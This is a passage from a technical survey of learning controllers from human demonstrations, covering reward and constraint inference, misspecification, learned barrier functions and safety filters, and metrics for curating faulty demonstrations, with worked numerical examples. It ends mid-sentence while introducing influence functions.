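Armstrong and Mindermann argue that more data and better algorithms would not remove the difficulty. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is a cost with its sign reversed, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. The learner observes the policy π and has to find a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

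Any reward R is consistent with a person's policy π, because at least one planner turns R into π, namely the planner that ignores its input and always produces π. Collecting more behaviour does not resolve this ambiguity, which remains even when the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. Asking the person what they wanted does not resolve it either, because their explanation is one more action, and the learner needs to know how honest and self-aware they are before it can use the explanation.

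The usual way out of such problems is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits is enough to compute π, so it can't be much simpler than π itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum. For the one-number system they are:

- a planner that always outputs −0.7x, with a reward of zero for everything
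- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward for choosing −0.7x
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a penalty for choosing −0.7x

The middle pair is essentially the copying cost again.

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, so somebody could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann answer by considering only languages that can briefly express basic operations, such as changing a sign or finding a maximum. This restriction seems fair, although nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

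The argument also depends on the sensible pair being more complex than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove. They observe that a full account of someone's biases contains a lot of numerical detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what the person will pay for chocolate and wine. People also disagree, across and within cultures, about which choices are rational, so a sensible account has to include judgements that π doesn't settle. Someone might still discover a short theory of human rationality, but Armstrong and Mindermann treat the long failure to find one as evidence, though not proof, that none exists.

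Even if that conjecture is false, simplicity can't determine the sign of the reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. The demonstrator of the one-number system might want small deviations and be good at getting them, or might want large ones and consistently do the opposite of what would produce them. Without further assumptions, for any policy a machine adopts, there is a reward that fits the person's behaviour and under which the policy's shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

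Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about people's goals or rationality that observation can't supply. People must share some of these, since they often agree about what others want. For many control tasks, the necessary assumptions are easy to accept. For example, requiring a non-negative weight on lane deviation is enough to rule out the interpretation that a driver wants to leave the road. Judging how much of a surgeon's risk-taking was deliberate is much harder.

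### Small errors in the assumed model

If no model of behaviour is exactly right, an engineer needs to know whether a nearly correct one is good enough. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which departures from the standard models lead to faulty conclusions. Their sensitivity analysis measures the resulting error on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders.

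A wrong value of β is harmless, because it only changes the scale of the inferred reward. But if the discount factor or the model of the dynamics is even slightly wrong, the standard models can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

Shaping explains the result for discounting. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.98 when the demonstrator's is 0.99. The learner can add 0.98Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the cost without changing the behaviour it predicts. Under the demonstrator's discount factor, these terms no longer cancel, and an extra −0.01Φ(next state) remains at every step. If Φ reaches 10,000, the extra term has a magnitude of 100, much larger than a typical cost.

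Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny change in the observed policy can correspond to a nearly opposite reward, for any model in which the policy depends continuously on the reward. Consider a noisily rational person with β = 1 who chooses between two options whose costs differ by 0.01. They choose the lower-cost option 50.25% of the time, and would choose it 49.75% of the time if their preference were reversed. Even 40,000 choices leave a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, half the gap between those rates. Confusing the two preferences hardly matters for this choice, but it could matter on another machine, where the same preference may have larger consequences.

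These are worst cases over very large families of rewards. In the one-number system, which has a single unknown weight, wrong assumptions do much less harm. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the demonstrator doesn't discount at all, it infers q = 0.72 instead of 0.56, and the best gain for that cost without discounting is 0.74 instead of 0.70. If it uses 1.1 for the factor that is actually 1.2, it infers q = 0.98, which leads to a gain of 0.79 on the real machine. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted family must still contain the true reward.

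### Using the cost on a different machine

A cost is meant to stay valid when the machine changes, as it did under the heavier load. Suppose now that the actuator of the one-number system loses three quarters of its strength:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + 0.25u(t)

The copied policy u = −0.7x now multiplies the deviation by 1.025 at every step, so the system slowly diverges. Re-optimising the original cost for the weakened machine gives a gain of 1.68, which shrinks the deviation by 22% per step. An engineer who knows about the fault can therefore repair the controller without a new demonstration.

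The copying cost fails here. Its minimum is still u = −0.7x, because the shaping terms no longer cancel when the next state is something other than 1.2x + u. Suppose the actuator is reversed, so that the next state is 1.2x − u. The original cost then gives u = 0.7x, which halves the deviation at each step, but the copying cost gives u = −0.7x, which multiplies it by 1.9.

A cost transfers better than a policy only if the learner has separated the demonstrator's aims from the machine's dynamics. In Wang and colleagues' pendulum experiment, inverse optimal control coped with model errors better than behaviour cloning, but the researchers had chosen the possible cost terms in advance. The result supports learning a cost when the engineer already knows its form. It is weaker evidence for a flexible cost, such as a large neural network, which could represent a penalty for departing from the demonstrator's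 actions as easily as the demonstrator's own cost.

### Errors that an optimiser exploits

Optimising a slightly wrong cost can be more dangerous than copying slightly wrong actions. An optimiser searches for the policy with the lowest inferred cost, so it favours regions where the inferred cost is too low. These are most likely to be regions the recordings don't cover, where there are no data to correct the estimate.

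Suppose that noisy recordings of the one-number system, all between −1 and 1, lead a learner to the cost

0.56x² − 0.04x⁴ + u²

The false term changes the cost of the demonstrator's run from x = 1 by only 3%. But beyond x = 3.74 the cost of the state becomes negative, so larger deviations count as a benefit. Over 11 steps from x = 1, the demonstrator's policy costs about 1.4 and doing nothing costs about −44.5. An optimiser that plans 11 steps ahead would therefore do nothing, and after eight steps the system would be past the breaking point of 4. Copying the demonstrator's gain with a 3% error would still bring the system safely to rest.

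A wrong inferred cost can still lead to a better gain than direct copying, as it did in the earlier example with noisy measurements of the state. The danger of a wrong cost grows with the flexibility of the cost and with how far the optimiser may go from the recordings. Engineers can limit this danger by using cost terms that can't become negative, checking the cost over the whole operating range, and penalising plans that leave the recorded region. But a strong penalty for leaving that region also prevents the controller from adapting to a changed machine.

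### Planning with several possible costs

Instead of committing to one cost, a learner can keep every cost that fits the recordings, or give each a probability. The engineer then has to decide how to combine them. Suppose that only the original cost and the copying cost remain for the one-number system, and the actuator has dropped to a quarter of its strength. Each plan in the table chooses a constant gain by comparing total costs from x = 1:

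| Plan | Gain | Deviation multiplied each step by |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the copying cost | 0.70 | 1.03 |
| Trust the original cost | 1.68 | 0.78 |
| Minimise the average of the two | 1.34 | 0.87 |
| Minimise the larger of the two | 1.68 | 0.78 |
| Minimise the larger, with the copying cost multiplied by 10 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Averaging the candidate costs and planning for the worst one both stabilise the machine, because the original cost becomes infinite if the deviation keeps growing. However, the worst-case plan depends on the scale of each cost, which the recordings can't determine because multiplying a cost by 10 does not change the behaviour of an exactly optimal demonstrator. The engineer has to choose the scale on other grounds, for example by giving every cost the same value for a known accident.

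Worst-case planning can also make a controller too conservative to be useful. If one of the remaining candidate cost functions heavily penalises any movement near a pedestrian, a car may not pull away from a crowded kerb. Neither method helps if the true cost function is not among the candidates, which is likely when the learner assumes the wrong model of the demonstrator's behaviour.

The learner can narrow the set of candidate costs by asking for demonstrations in situations where they predict different actions. Another recording on the original machine would not distinguish the two costs, since both predict −0.7x there. On the weakened machine at x = 1, the original cost predicts a push of −1.68 and the copying cost predicts −0.7. If the demonstrator is noisily rational with β = 1 and the two costs start out equally likely, one push of −1.7 raises the probability of the original cost to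 about 90%.

Such questions usually involve unfamiliar or dangerous situations, because the costs already imply the same behaviour in ordinary ones. A simulator makes the questions safe to ask, but the demonstrator may behave differently when nothing is at stake. The learner also interprets each answer using its model of behaviour. If an operator habitually pushes too weakly on an unfamiliar machine, the answer might be −0.9 even under the original cost, and the learner would move towards the copying cost. Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned rewards carefully and combining demonstrations with other kinds of data. For instance, an engineer could ask the operator to choose between two simulated runs, since an operator who pushes too weakly may still recognise the better result.

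## Inferring constraints and safe regions

A controller can accept a higher cost on one objective to reduce another, but it must always satisfy its constraints. If a demonstrator's car always stays off the pavement, the recordings may fit either a high cost for driving there or a constraint that forbids it. The two can lead to different behaviour in situations the recordings don't cover.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a short route earns 10 points and a detour earns 9, but the demonstrator always takes the detour. A learner could explain this by inferring either that the short route crosses a forbidden state or that this state carries a penalty of, say, 1.5 points. In a new place where the detour earns only 8 points, a planner with the penalty takes the short route, which is still worth 8.5 after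 the penalty, while a planner with the constraint keeps to the detour. However, if the demonstrator merely disliked that state, the planner with the constraint will refuse to enter it even in an emergency.

Some methods infer only a *soft* constraint, which caps the expected number of violations per run. A hard constraint needs a cap of zero, while a cap of 0.01 allows the policy to break the rule in one run out of a hundred.

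### The cheaper route

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) infer constraints from the routes a demonstrator did not take. If a demonstrator who minimises an objective did not take an available route with a lower objective value, something on that route must have been forbidden.

Suppose a robot crosses a floor of 15 squares. It can move to any neighbouring square, including diagonally, and its cost is the distance it travels. One recording (R) looks like this:

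| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | | | R | | |
| Middle | Start | R | ? | R | Goal |
| Bottom | | | | | |

The robot travelled 1 + 1.41 + 1.41 + 1 = 4.83 units. The only shorter route, straight across, is 4 units long. The recording shows that the squares in columns 2 and 4 are safe, so the forbidden square must be the one labelled "?", although nothing on the floor identifies it.

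If the robot had instead moved up at once and come down at the end, the distance would still have been 4.83, but the learner could have concluded only that at least one of the three squares between start and goal is forbidden, which leaves seven possible combinations.

This inference has three premises: the learner knows the demonstrator's cost, the demonstrator is close to optimal, and the learner knows the dynamics.

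If the learner assumes the wrong cost function, it can infer a constraint that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Suppose the unmarked square is thick carpet, and crossing it takes as much effort as one extra unit of distance. The straight route then costs 5, so the demonstrator was right to go round, but a learner that counts only distance will infer that the carpet is forbidden. If the square is actually a hole and the learner assumes it is carpet, the learner will find no lower-cost route than the demonstrated one, so it won't infer that the square is forbidden.

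A careless demonstrator also weakens the conclusion. If the demonstrator's cost c may exceed the best possible by up to a fraction δ, Chou and colleagues treat a route as unsafe only if it costs less than c/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.2 this threshold is 4.02, so the straight route still counts as unsafe. With δ = 0.25 it is 3.86, and the learner can conclude nothing. For people steering a simulated car, they treated any route whose cost was more than 10% below the demonstrator's as certainly unsafe. For smaller differences, they assigned a probability of being unsafe that fell steadily to zero as the difference shrank.

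An incorrect dynamics model causes similar errors. A driver may swing wide round a bend because the car can't turn any tighter. If the learner's model allows a tighter turn, the learner will find a shorter path and infer that the inside of the bend is forbidden.

Even with the right dynamics, the inferred limit may apply only to the machine that produced the recordings. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that constraint inference recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, not only those where it has already happened. In the one-number system, the breaking point is 4, but with an actuator limit of 0.7 the safe set ends at 3.5. A careful demonstrator stays within 3.5, so the learner infers 3.5 as the limit. With an actuator limit of 1, the system could safely go up to 4. With an actuator limit of 0.5, failure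 is inevitable beyond 2.5, so the inferred limit would be dangerously loose.

### Areas that are certainly safe or unsafe

Several forbidden areas usually fit the same recordings. Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells and give each cell z a value O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. Every recording and every cheaper route then adds a condition:

Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells of each recorded run

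Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells of each cheaper route

A solver looks for values that satisfy all the conditions set by the data. To test whether a cell is certainly forbidden, the learner marks it as allowed and runs the solver again. If no solution exists, every forbidden area that fits the data contains that cell.

In one test, Chou and colleagues used a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden area, so there were about 34 million possible areas at the start. The table gives the number that remained after each demonstration:

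| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using only the recorded runs | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Using the cheaper routes as well | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

More demonstrations would not reduce the last three candidates to one, because they differ in two cells and no task has a route with a lower objective value that passes through only one of those cells.

Chou and colleagues also prove that if the machine moves at most a distance Δx per step, the learner can be certain that a state is forbidden only if it lies within Δx of the forbidden area's edge. Any route to a deeper state has to cross this outer layer, so the layer alone could explain why the demonstrator avoided the route. Knowing the whole layer would be enough to keep the machine out of the deeper states, but with some cost functions the learner can identify only part of it. When the cost is distance, for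 example, the learner can't be certain about cells along a long straight edge, because no shorter route enters just one of them.

An engineer who knows the shape of the forbidden area can fill such gaps. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) describes the area by a few parameters θ and finds the values for which the recorded runs satisfy the KKT conditions for a local optimum. A state is guaranteed safe if it lies outside the area for all of these values, and guaranteed unsafe if it lies inside for all of them. For example, if the area is a single upright rectangle and two opposite corners are known, everything between them is certainly forbidden, but this guarantee fails if the real area is two separate posts.

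### Inverse constrained reinforcement learning

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* infers constraints by repeatedly comparing the demonstrator with a policy that the learner trains. The cost c is normally known. The learner looks for a violation score v, which should be high for forbidden states and actions, and a price λ for each unit of violation. Apart from a term that keeps the policy somewhat random, the objective that Liu and colleagues give amounts to

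max over v, max over λ, min over π: E_π[c + λv] − E\*[c + λv] − λε

where E_π averages over the policy's runs, E\* averages over the demonstrator's, and ε is the permitted violation. The policy π minimises its cost plus the price of its violations. The price rises while the policy exceeds the permitted amount. The score v rises where the policy goes and the demonstrator doesn't.

On the floor of 15 squares, the first policy drives straight across. The learner compares this path with the recording, raises the score of the unmarked square, and trains a second policy that goes round it. The method can work without a model of the machine, but then the learner has to try out its policies, and the first one drives into the hole. This part of the training should therefore be done in a simulator.

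The best-known family of methods uses the maximum-entropy model but gives forbidden runs zero probability. As Liu and colleagues explain, a method by Scobee and Sastry adds forbidden states one at a time, each time choosing the one that best explains why likely routes are missing from the recordings. For continuous states, Malik and colleagues replaced the list of states with a neural network that estimates the probability that an action is allowed. Some other families deal with machines that respond partly at random, while others keep a probability for each possible constraint when there are few recordings.

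The maximum-entropy approach can infer a constraint from what is only a habit. Suppose the demonstrator always passes above the hole, although passing below it is equally short. If every run takes four moves and cost equals distance, the recorded route has a probability of 6% with no constraint. Forbidding the hole raises this to 12.5%. Also forbidding the square below it raises the probability to 25%, because this removes half of the remaining routes. After ten identical runs, the data are 1,024 times more probable with the second prohibition than without it.

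The explanation that best fits the recordings is that every state the demonstrator did not visit is forbidden. To prevent this, the learner subtracts a penalty from the log-probability for each forbidden state. In this example, a penalty of just over 6.9 would keep the square below the hole from being forbidden after ten runs, but not after eleven. The engineer has to choose the penalty, since the recordings don't determine it. Chou and colleagues' inference doesn't make the mistake of forbidding this square, because the route below the hole is no better than the recorded one under the demonstrator's objective.

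### Barrier functions from safe runs

To stay within a safe region, a controller needs to know which actions keep it there. A *control barrier function* h supplies this information. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. In its simplest form, the rule for actions is

dh/dt ≥ −κ h(x)

for some positive constant κ. The state may approach the edge, but must slow down as it does so, and on the edge itself h may not decrease.

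For example, in a continuous version of the one-number system, dx/dt = 0.2x + u, the barrier function h(x) = 0.81 − x² gives a safe set from −0.9 to 0.9. With κ = 1, the rule allows any action up to 0.46 at x = 0.5, including a moderate push outwards. At x = 0.9 it requires an inward push of at least 0.18.

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, show how to learn such a function when the dynamics are known and every recorded run is safe. The recordings contain no unsafe states, so the method makes some up. It draws a small ball of radius ε around each recorded state and labels a thin layer outside the balls as unsafe. The engineer must make sure that the balls themselves contain no real hazard. The learner then looks for a smooth function h that meets three conditions with some margin:

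- h is positive at the recorded states, except those close to the layer
- h is negative at sample points throughout the layer
- at every recorded state, the demonstrator's action satisfies the rule for dh/dt

These conditions cover only individual points, so the proof must extend them to the gaps between. If a condition holds with margin γ at one point, and the quantity it concerns changes by at most L per unit of distance, the condition also holds everywhere within γ/L of that point. If the points are dense enough for these neighbourhoods to cover the gaps, h is a valid barrier function, and a sufficiently smooth controller that follows the rule will never let the machine leave the safe set. This is a much stronger guarantee than a low average error, but it assumes that the model of the machine is exact.

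In the example, the demonstrator's action −0.7x satisfies the rule with a margin of 0.81 at every state, and the slope nearby is less than 2, so recorded states at −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 are close enough together to cover the range from −1 to 1. At five states per variable, a machine with six state variables would need 15,625 recorded states, and one with twelve would need 244 million. Robey and colleagues accept that this growth is undesirable, but point out that demonstrations occupy only a small part of the space.

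The resulting safe set can also be much smaller than the region that is actually safe. In the example, it covers only about a quarter of the range from −3.5 to 3.5 in which the machine could stay safe. In one of Robey and colleagues' simulations, the demonstrator moved around a ring, and the certified set was a narrower ring with radii from about 0.23 to 0.40. The harmless area in the middle counted as unsafe because no run had entered it. They also describe an extension that leaves an enclosed area like this unlabelled, since the machine can't reach a real hazard from there without crossing the certified ring.

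Robey and colleagues advise demonstrators to show how to move away from danger, because this makes the third condition easier to meet. A demonstrator who never gets near the edge, like ALVINN's driver, provides no such examples. When h is a neural network, the proof needs a limit on how fast the network's slope changes. The only general method the researchers knew of was to estimate this limit from samples, which weakens the guarantee.

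### Filters that people teach

A *safety filter* checks each action that a policy proposes and replaces any that would take the system out of the safe set. Engineers can build a filter from a known model alone, but three studies have built filters from demonstration data.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, ask people to demonstrate nearly dangerous states to the robot. A person might move an arm towards a stationary robot and stop where the distance begins to feel too small. A neural network learns a barrier function that is positive for states in safe demonstrations and negative for these nearly dangerous ones. They train the policy with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward by learning to distinguish the policy's runs from the demonstrator's.

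At each step, the filter draws a batch of actions from the policy and uses a model of the machine to predict where each would lead. It averages the actions that satisfy the barrier rule, so the result still serves the task. If the average breaks the rule, the filter uses the nearest safe action in the batch. If too few actions are safe, it searches more widely.

| | Behaviour cloning | AIRL | AIRL with filter |
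|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car among 16 others: reached target | 17.9% | 46.8% | 49.2% |
| Simulated car: dangerous runs | 65.7% | 75.4% | 4.2% |
| Simulated arm pushing a top-heavy block: succeeded | 22.7% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Simulated arm: dangerous runs | 72.3% | 31.3% | 0% |
| Real robot cutting food beside a person: succeeded | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Real robot: dangerous runs | 100% | 100% | 0% |

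The simulated figures come from 100 runs for each of ten random seeds, and the difference in safety is large. The real robot made only ten runs with each method. A robot with a 10% chance of hitting the person in each run would still have a 35% chance of completing ten runs without hitting them. For the cutting task, the filter also had 450 near-dangerous examples, which behaviour cloning and AIRL are not designed to use. The comparison therefore shows the value of those examples as much as that of the barrier function.

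In a separate test with a known barrier function, the learned function classified 4.1% of the unsafe states as safe, so a filter using it would not intervene in those states. Yang and colleagues also report good results when up to half of the training labels were wrong. This is hard to accept as stated, because randomly flipping half of the labels would leave no information about which states are safe.

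Twelve people then taught a robot to serve coffee while they reached for a book. Some runs used a barrier function trained on the person's own examples, and others used one trained on everybody's. One participant said that the personal version matched their comfort zone exactly, and another found the pooled version too cautious, but ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly. Yang and colleagues describe their safety assurance as empirical, not absolute. They assume that every state in a task demonstration is safe and that people can demonstrate near-dangerous states, though they admit that such demonstrations may be impossible in driving.

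### Filters for policies that use cameras

The other two studies, both from the University of New Hampshire, concern robot arms that act on camera images and have no model of their surroundings. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, define the safe set as the positions from which the camera can see the goal and the policy's own vision network can recognise it. They generate positions near the demonstrated ones, render the view from each in a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, and measure how closely that view resembles the demonstration images. When the arm is about to leave the set, the filter makes the smallest correction that keeps it inside.

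On a real robot arm sorting sweets, two kinds of diffusion policy succeeded in 50% to 70% of runs without the filter and in 82% to 87% with it. When the researchers disturbed the arm or added unfamiliar objects, success rates fell to 42% to 58% without the filter and 79% to 84% with it.

Ahmed and colleagues call this an "execution guarantee", meaning that the policy reaches its own best success rate, whatever that is. The proof assumes that the arm can move immediately in any direction, that nothing unexpected blocks the view, and that a policy which can see and recognise the goal will reach it. The last assumption is doubtful, because more than one in eight real runs still failed.

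Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, add examples of failure. From about 100 photographs, they build a simulated copy of the scene in 20 minutes. They then run the policy in it about 500 times per task, with objects shifted by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 30 degrees. About 40% of these runs fail, without any risk to the real robot. A network combines three scores, for whether the robot can see, recognise and grasp the object, into one number h. A second network estimates the lowest value that h will reach later in the run:

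Q(x, u) = min( h(x, u), γ Q(next state, next action) )

where γ is a discount factor. A negative Q means that failure is likely even if everything looks fine now. The filter then adjusts the action in small steps in the direction that raises Q fastest, and stops the robot if ten steps aren't enough.

Across two tasks, the policy alone succeeded in 20% to 25% of runs. With the filter it succeeded in every run, 200 per task in simulation and 50 per task on the real arm. Two of the figures for the policy alone can't be exact, since 25% of 50 runs is not a whole number and neither is 23.3% of 200. The difference between the success rates with and without the filter is too large for this to matter much. But 50 successes in 50 runs are still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%.

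Ahmed and Begum also tested whether disagreement among five separately trained policies could predict failure. Disagreement did barely better than chance, because the policies tended to agree on the same wrong action. Robot-gated correction that relies on such disagreement could miss failures for the same reason. A learned barrier function detected unsafe states almost as well as Q did, but its value was nearly constant across them, so it gave the filter no direction in which to correct the action.

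In both studies, "safe" means that the task will succeed. None of the scores measures the distance to a person, so a grasp could count as safe even if the arm hit somebody's hand while picking up the sweet. The assurance also covers only disturbances within the tested range. Even within that range, the simulated copy predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

### Rules, habits and lucky escapes

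A recording contains evidence of a constraint only if the constraint changes what the demonstrator does. In the one-number system, the best run from x = 1 is the same whether the breaking point is 2 or 400, so repeating it gives the learner no more information about the breaking point. The learner needs runs that would have crossed the limit if the demonstrator had considered only the cost.

Demonstrators sometimes avoid a place for personal reasons, even when this takes extra time or effort. Suppose a driver always passes parked vans 2 metres away when 1 metre would be enough. Passing closer is shorter, so a method that treats unused shorter routes as forbidden will rule out the strip between 1 and 2 metres from the van. The car may then wait behind a van in a narrow street where any driver would go past. Recordings from several drivers help, because the drivers probably follow the same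 rules of the road but have different habits.

Constraints can depend on circumstances. Liu and colleagues use the example of merging on a motorway, where a safe gap is shorter in slow, dense traffic than in fast traffic or bad weather. A learner without weather data has to fit one limit to all the recordings. If most of them come from dry days, the gap it learns may be too short for rain.

Adding more drivers also carries a risk, because both the cheaper-route method and Yang and colleagues' filter treat every state in a demonstration as safe. If one driver out of fifty passes a van at 30 centimetres without a collision, both methods will allow that gap, even if the other 49 drivers left more room.

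## Faults in demonstrations and their effect on the policy

The size of a fault in a demonstration is a poor guide to the damage it does to the policy. A demonstrator's shaky hand may not harm a cloned policy, but the policy will learn a small mistake that the demonstrator repeats every time. The damage depends on how training handles the fault, which differs for random error, systematic error, inconsistency between demonstrators, reliance on information the learner lacks, and the absence of emergencies and recoveries from the demonstrations.

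### What cloning does with each fault

*Random error* in the actions averages zero in every state. Training with squared loss fits the average action in each state, so these errors cancel as recordings accumulate. Collecting 100 times as many recordings cuts the remaining error to about a tenth. A policy that models the whole distribution of actions, such as a diffusion policy, may reproduce some of the random error. Errors in the recorded states don't cancel, as the earlier example of noisy measurements showed.

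*Systematic error* is the same each time the system is in a given state. If the demonstrator always pushes 0.1 too far, so that u = −0.7x + 0.1, the system settles at 0.2 instead of zero, and it does the same under a policy that copies the demonstrator perfectly. More recordings only make the policy reproduce the error more exactly.

*Inconsistency between demonstrators* means that different people act differently in the same state. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, averaging their steering leads into the obstacle. A diffusion policy can pick one side, but if the drivers differ in skill, it will sometimes act like the least skilled of them. Averaging small differences can be useful, as the next section explains. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026) separates the effects of route and skill in a toy task where scripted operators pass a wall, grasp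 an object and carry it to a goal. With 270 demonstrations, replacing a single operator with six of mixed skill lowered success by 38 to 49 points. Passing the wall on opposite sides did little harm, because the robot's path was clear from the state.

*Reliance on information the learner lacks* can make a correct demonstration misleading. Suppose the demonstrator sits high enough to see over parked vans, but the learner's camera is too low to do so. A child is about to step out from behind one van in ten, and the demonstrator brakes fully for each child. Training with squared loss produces a policy that brakes at a tenth of full strength beside every van. A policy that reproduces the distribution of actions brakes fully beside one van in ten, chosen at random, so it fails to brake for nine children out of ten. The learner's best option is to slow down beside every van, but the demonstrator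 never showed this because it never needed to.

*Absence of emergencies and recoveries* is a fault of the collection as a whole, and it can occur even when every recording is perfect. If a driver has to make an emergency stop once in 1,000 hours on average, 100 hours of driving have about a 90% chance of containing none. The policy's action in an emergency then depends on how it extrapolates, and testing it on held-out recordings won't reveal a bad action if they contain no emergencies either.

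Engineers can compute some of the missing recoveries, as Pomerleau did with his shifted images. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025) does this for Diffusion Planner, a cloned planner that scored 89.19 out of 100 in simulations based on real traffic. The planner's training data include randomly displaced cars, each with a computed path back to the driver's trajectory. The score was 83.78 without the computed paths and 76.53 without the displacements as well. These recoveries demonstrate how to return a displaced car to its lane, but not how to respond to hazards such as a child running into the road.

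### An audit of quality metrics

The obvious remedy for bad demonstrations is *curation*, which means scoring each one and dropping the low-scoring ones before training. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) tested whether such scores find the bad demonstrations and whether dropping them improves the policy. In a simple simulator, a robot arm had to grasp an object and carry it to a goal. A scripted controller that knew the exact state supplied the clean demonstrations and succeeded almost every time.

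Bedi damaged 40% of the demonstrations. In one experiment he used mild faults, mainly shaking and tremor in the actions, along with detours and runs cut off about halfway. In the other, the gripper opened and dropped the object while the arm was still carrying it.

Seven metrics then scored every demonstration without access to the labels. Five of them used only actions:

- smoothness of the movement
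- length of the run
- spread of the actions, which Bedi calls entropy
- an isolation forest, an algorithm that looks for unusual combinations of action statistics
- an ensemble, which combines several such statistics

The other two also used the arm's path. The nearest-neighbour metric gives a low score to a demonstration that lies far from those most similar to it, and trajectory alignment compares each demonstration with the dataset as a whole.

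Bedi measured detection by the probability that a clean demonstration scores higher than a defective one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards. To measure the effect on the policy, he trained a policy on 150 of the demonstrations each metric kept and ran it 50 times, repeating this for each of three random seeds.

| Metric | Detection, mild faults | Detection, early release | Policy success, mild faults | Policy success, early release |
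|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | – | – | 72.0% | 62.7% |
| Isolation forest | 0.97 | 0.54 | 71.3% | 35.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.87 | 0.86 | not reported | 48.0% |
| Trajectory alignment | 0.53 | 0.76 | not reported | 37.3% |
| Length | 0.63 | 0.50 | 56.7% | 38.7% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 0.24 | 70.0% | 27.3% |
| Ensemble | 0.00 | 0.29 | 56.0% | 32.0% |
| Entropy | 0.00 | 0.47 | 41.3% | 30.7% |
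| No curation | – | – | 55.3% | 36.0% |

With mild faults, the isolation forest nearly closed the gap between uncurated and clean data. With early releases, the gap was much larger, and only the nearest-neighbour metric clearly helped. Bedi says this metric closed a third of the gap, but his figures (an increase from 36.0% to 48.0%, compared with 62.7% for clean data) put it at 45%.

Averaging explains much of the difference between the effects of shaking and early release. Shaking cancels out across demonstrations, but early release is a systematic error. If the gripper is open (1) in 40% of the recordings of some state and closed (0) in the rest, training with squared loss gives a command of 0.4, and more recordings from the same source don't move it towards 0.

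Bedi's figures suggest that smoothness carries some information about the early release, although he concludes that metrics using only actions cannot detect it. Smoothness has a detection value of 0.24, which is as far from chance (0.5) as trajectory alignment's 0.76, but it ranks the demonstrations the wrong way round. An engineer without labelled examples could not tell that the ranking needed reversing.

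The success rates are less reliable than the detection values. In the experiment with mild faults, smoothness led to 70.0% success although it detected faults no better than chance. Ensemble and entropy both ranked almost every defective demonstration above every clean one, yet the success rates of the resulting policies differed by 15 points. Bedi accepts that three seeds are too few for firm conclusions about success. He also tested only one task and one kind of policy, in a simulator without realistic contact forces. He chose the injected faults so that one kind would show in the actions and the other only in the arm's path, so the failure of action-only metrics on early releases partly results from the experiment's design.

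### Demonstrations from real operators

Real operators produce several faults at once, and nobody labels them. The robomimic dataset, released in 2021, made differences between operators easier to study. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) describes it as having 300 demonstrations of each task from six people, with labels for three levels of skill. The robomimic researchers found that removing the worst demonstrations could improve a policy significantly.

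Sojib and colleagues propose a score that needs no trained policy. They take the Fourier transform X of the gripper's position, which splits the movement into slow and fast oscillations, and add up the power at all frequencies Ω:

W = Σ |X(Ω)|²

A high W is supposed to indicate jerky, hesitant movement. Removing the half of the demonstrations with the highest W from robomimic and from a similar dataset by 15 lay users raised average success over eight tests from 58% to 74%. Removing demonstrations based on their skill labels gave 72%. On one lay-user task, removing the high-W demonstrations raised success from 31% to 86%.

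This seems to contradict Bedi's results for smoothness, but W may not measure smoothness at all. By a standard identity, Parseval's theorem, the sum over all frequencies equals

T Σ ‖x(t)‖²

where T is the number of time steps and x(t) is the position. If one person follows the same path as another at half the speed, T doubles and so does the sum, so W is four times as large even though the slower movement is smoother. The score probably works largely because unskilled operators take longer. In Bedi's early-release experiment, length had a detection value of exactly 0.50, presumably because dropping the object didn't change the length of the run.

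Sojib and colleagues also asked five older adults at a retirement facility to teach a real robot arm to open a microwave. Each gave 15 to 20 demonstrations, which the researchers used to adapt a large pretrained policy. Dropping the 40% of demonstrations with the highest W raised average success from 15% to 38%, with 20 test runs per person. This is a useful improvement, but the robot still failed about three attempts in five and is far from dependable.

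*Influence functions* offer a more direct way to judge a demonstration, by estimating how the trained policy would change if training gave one example z slightly more weight. For a quantity f that depends on the policy's parameters θ, the estimate is
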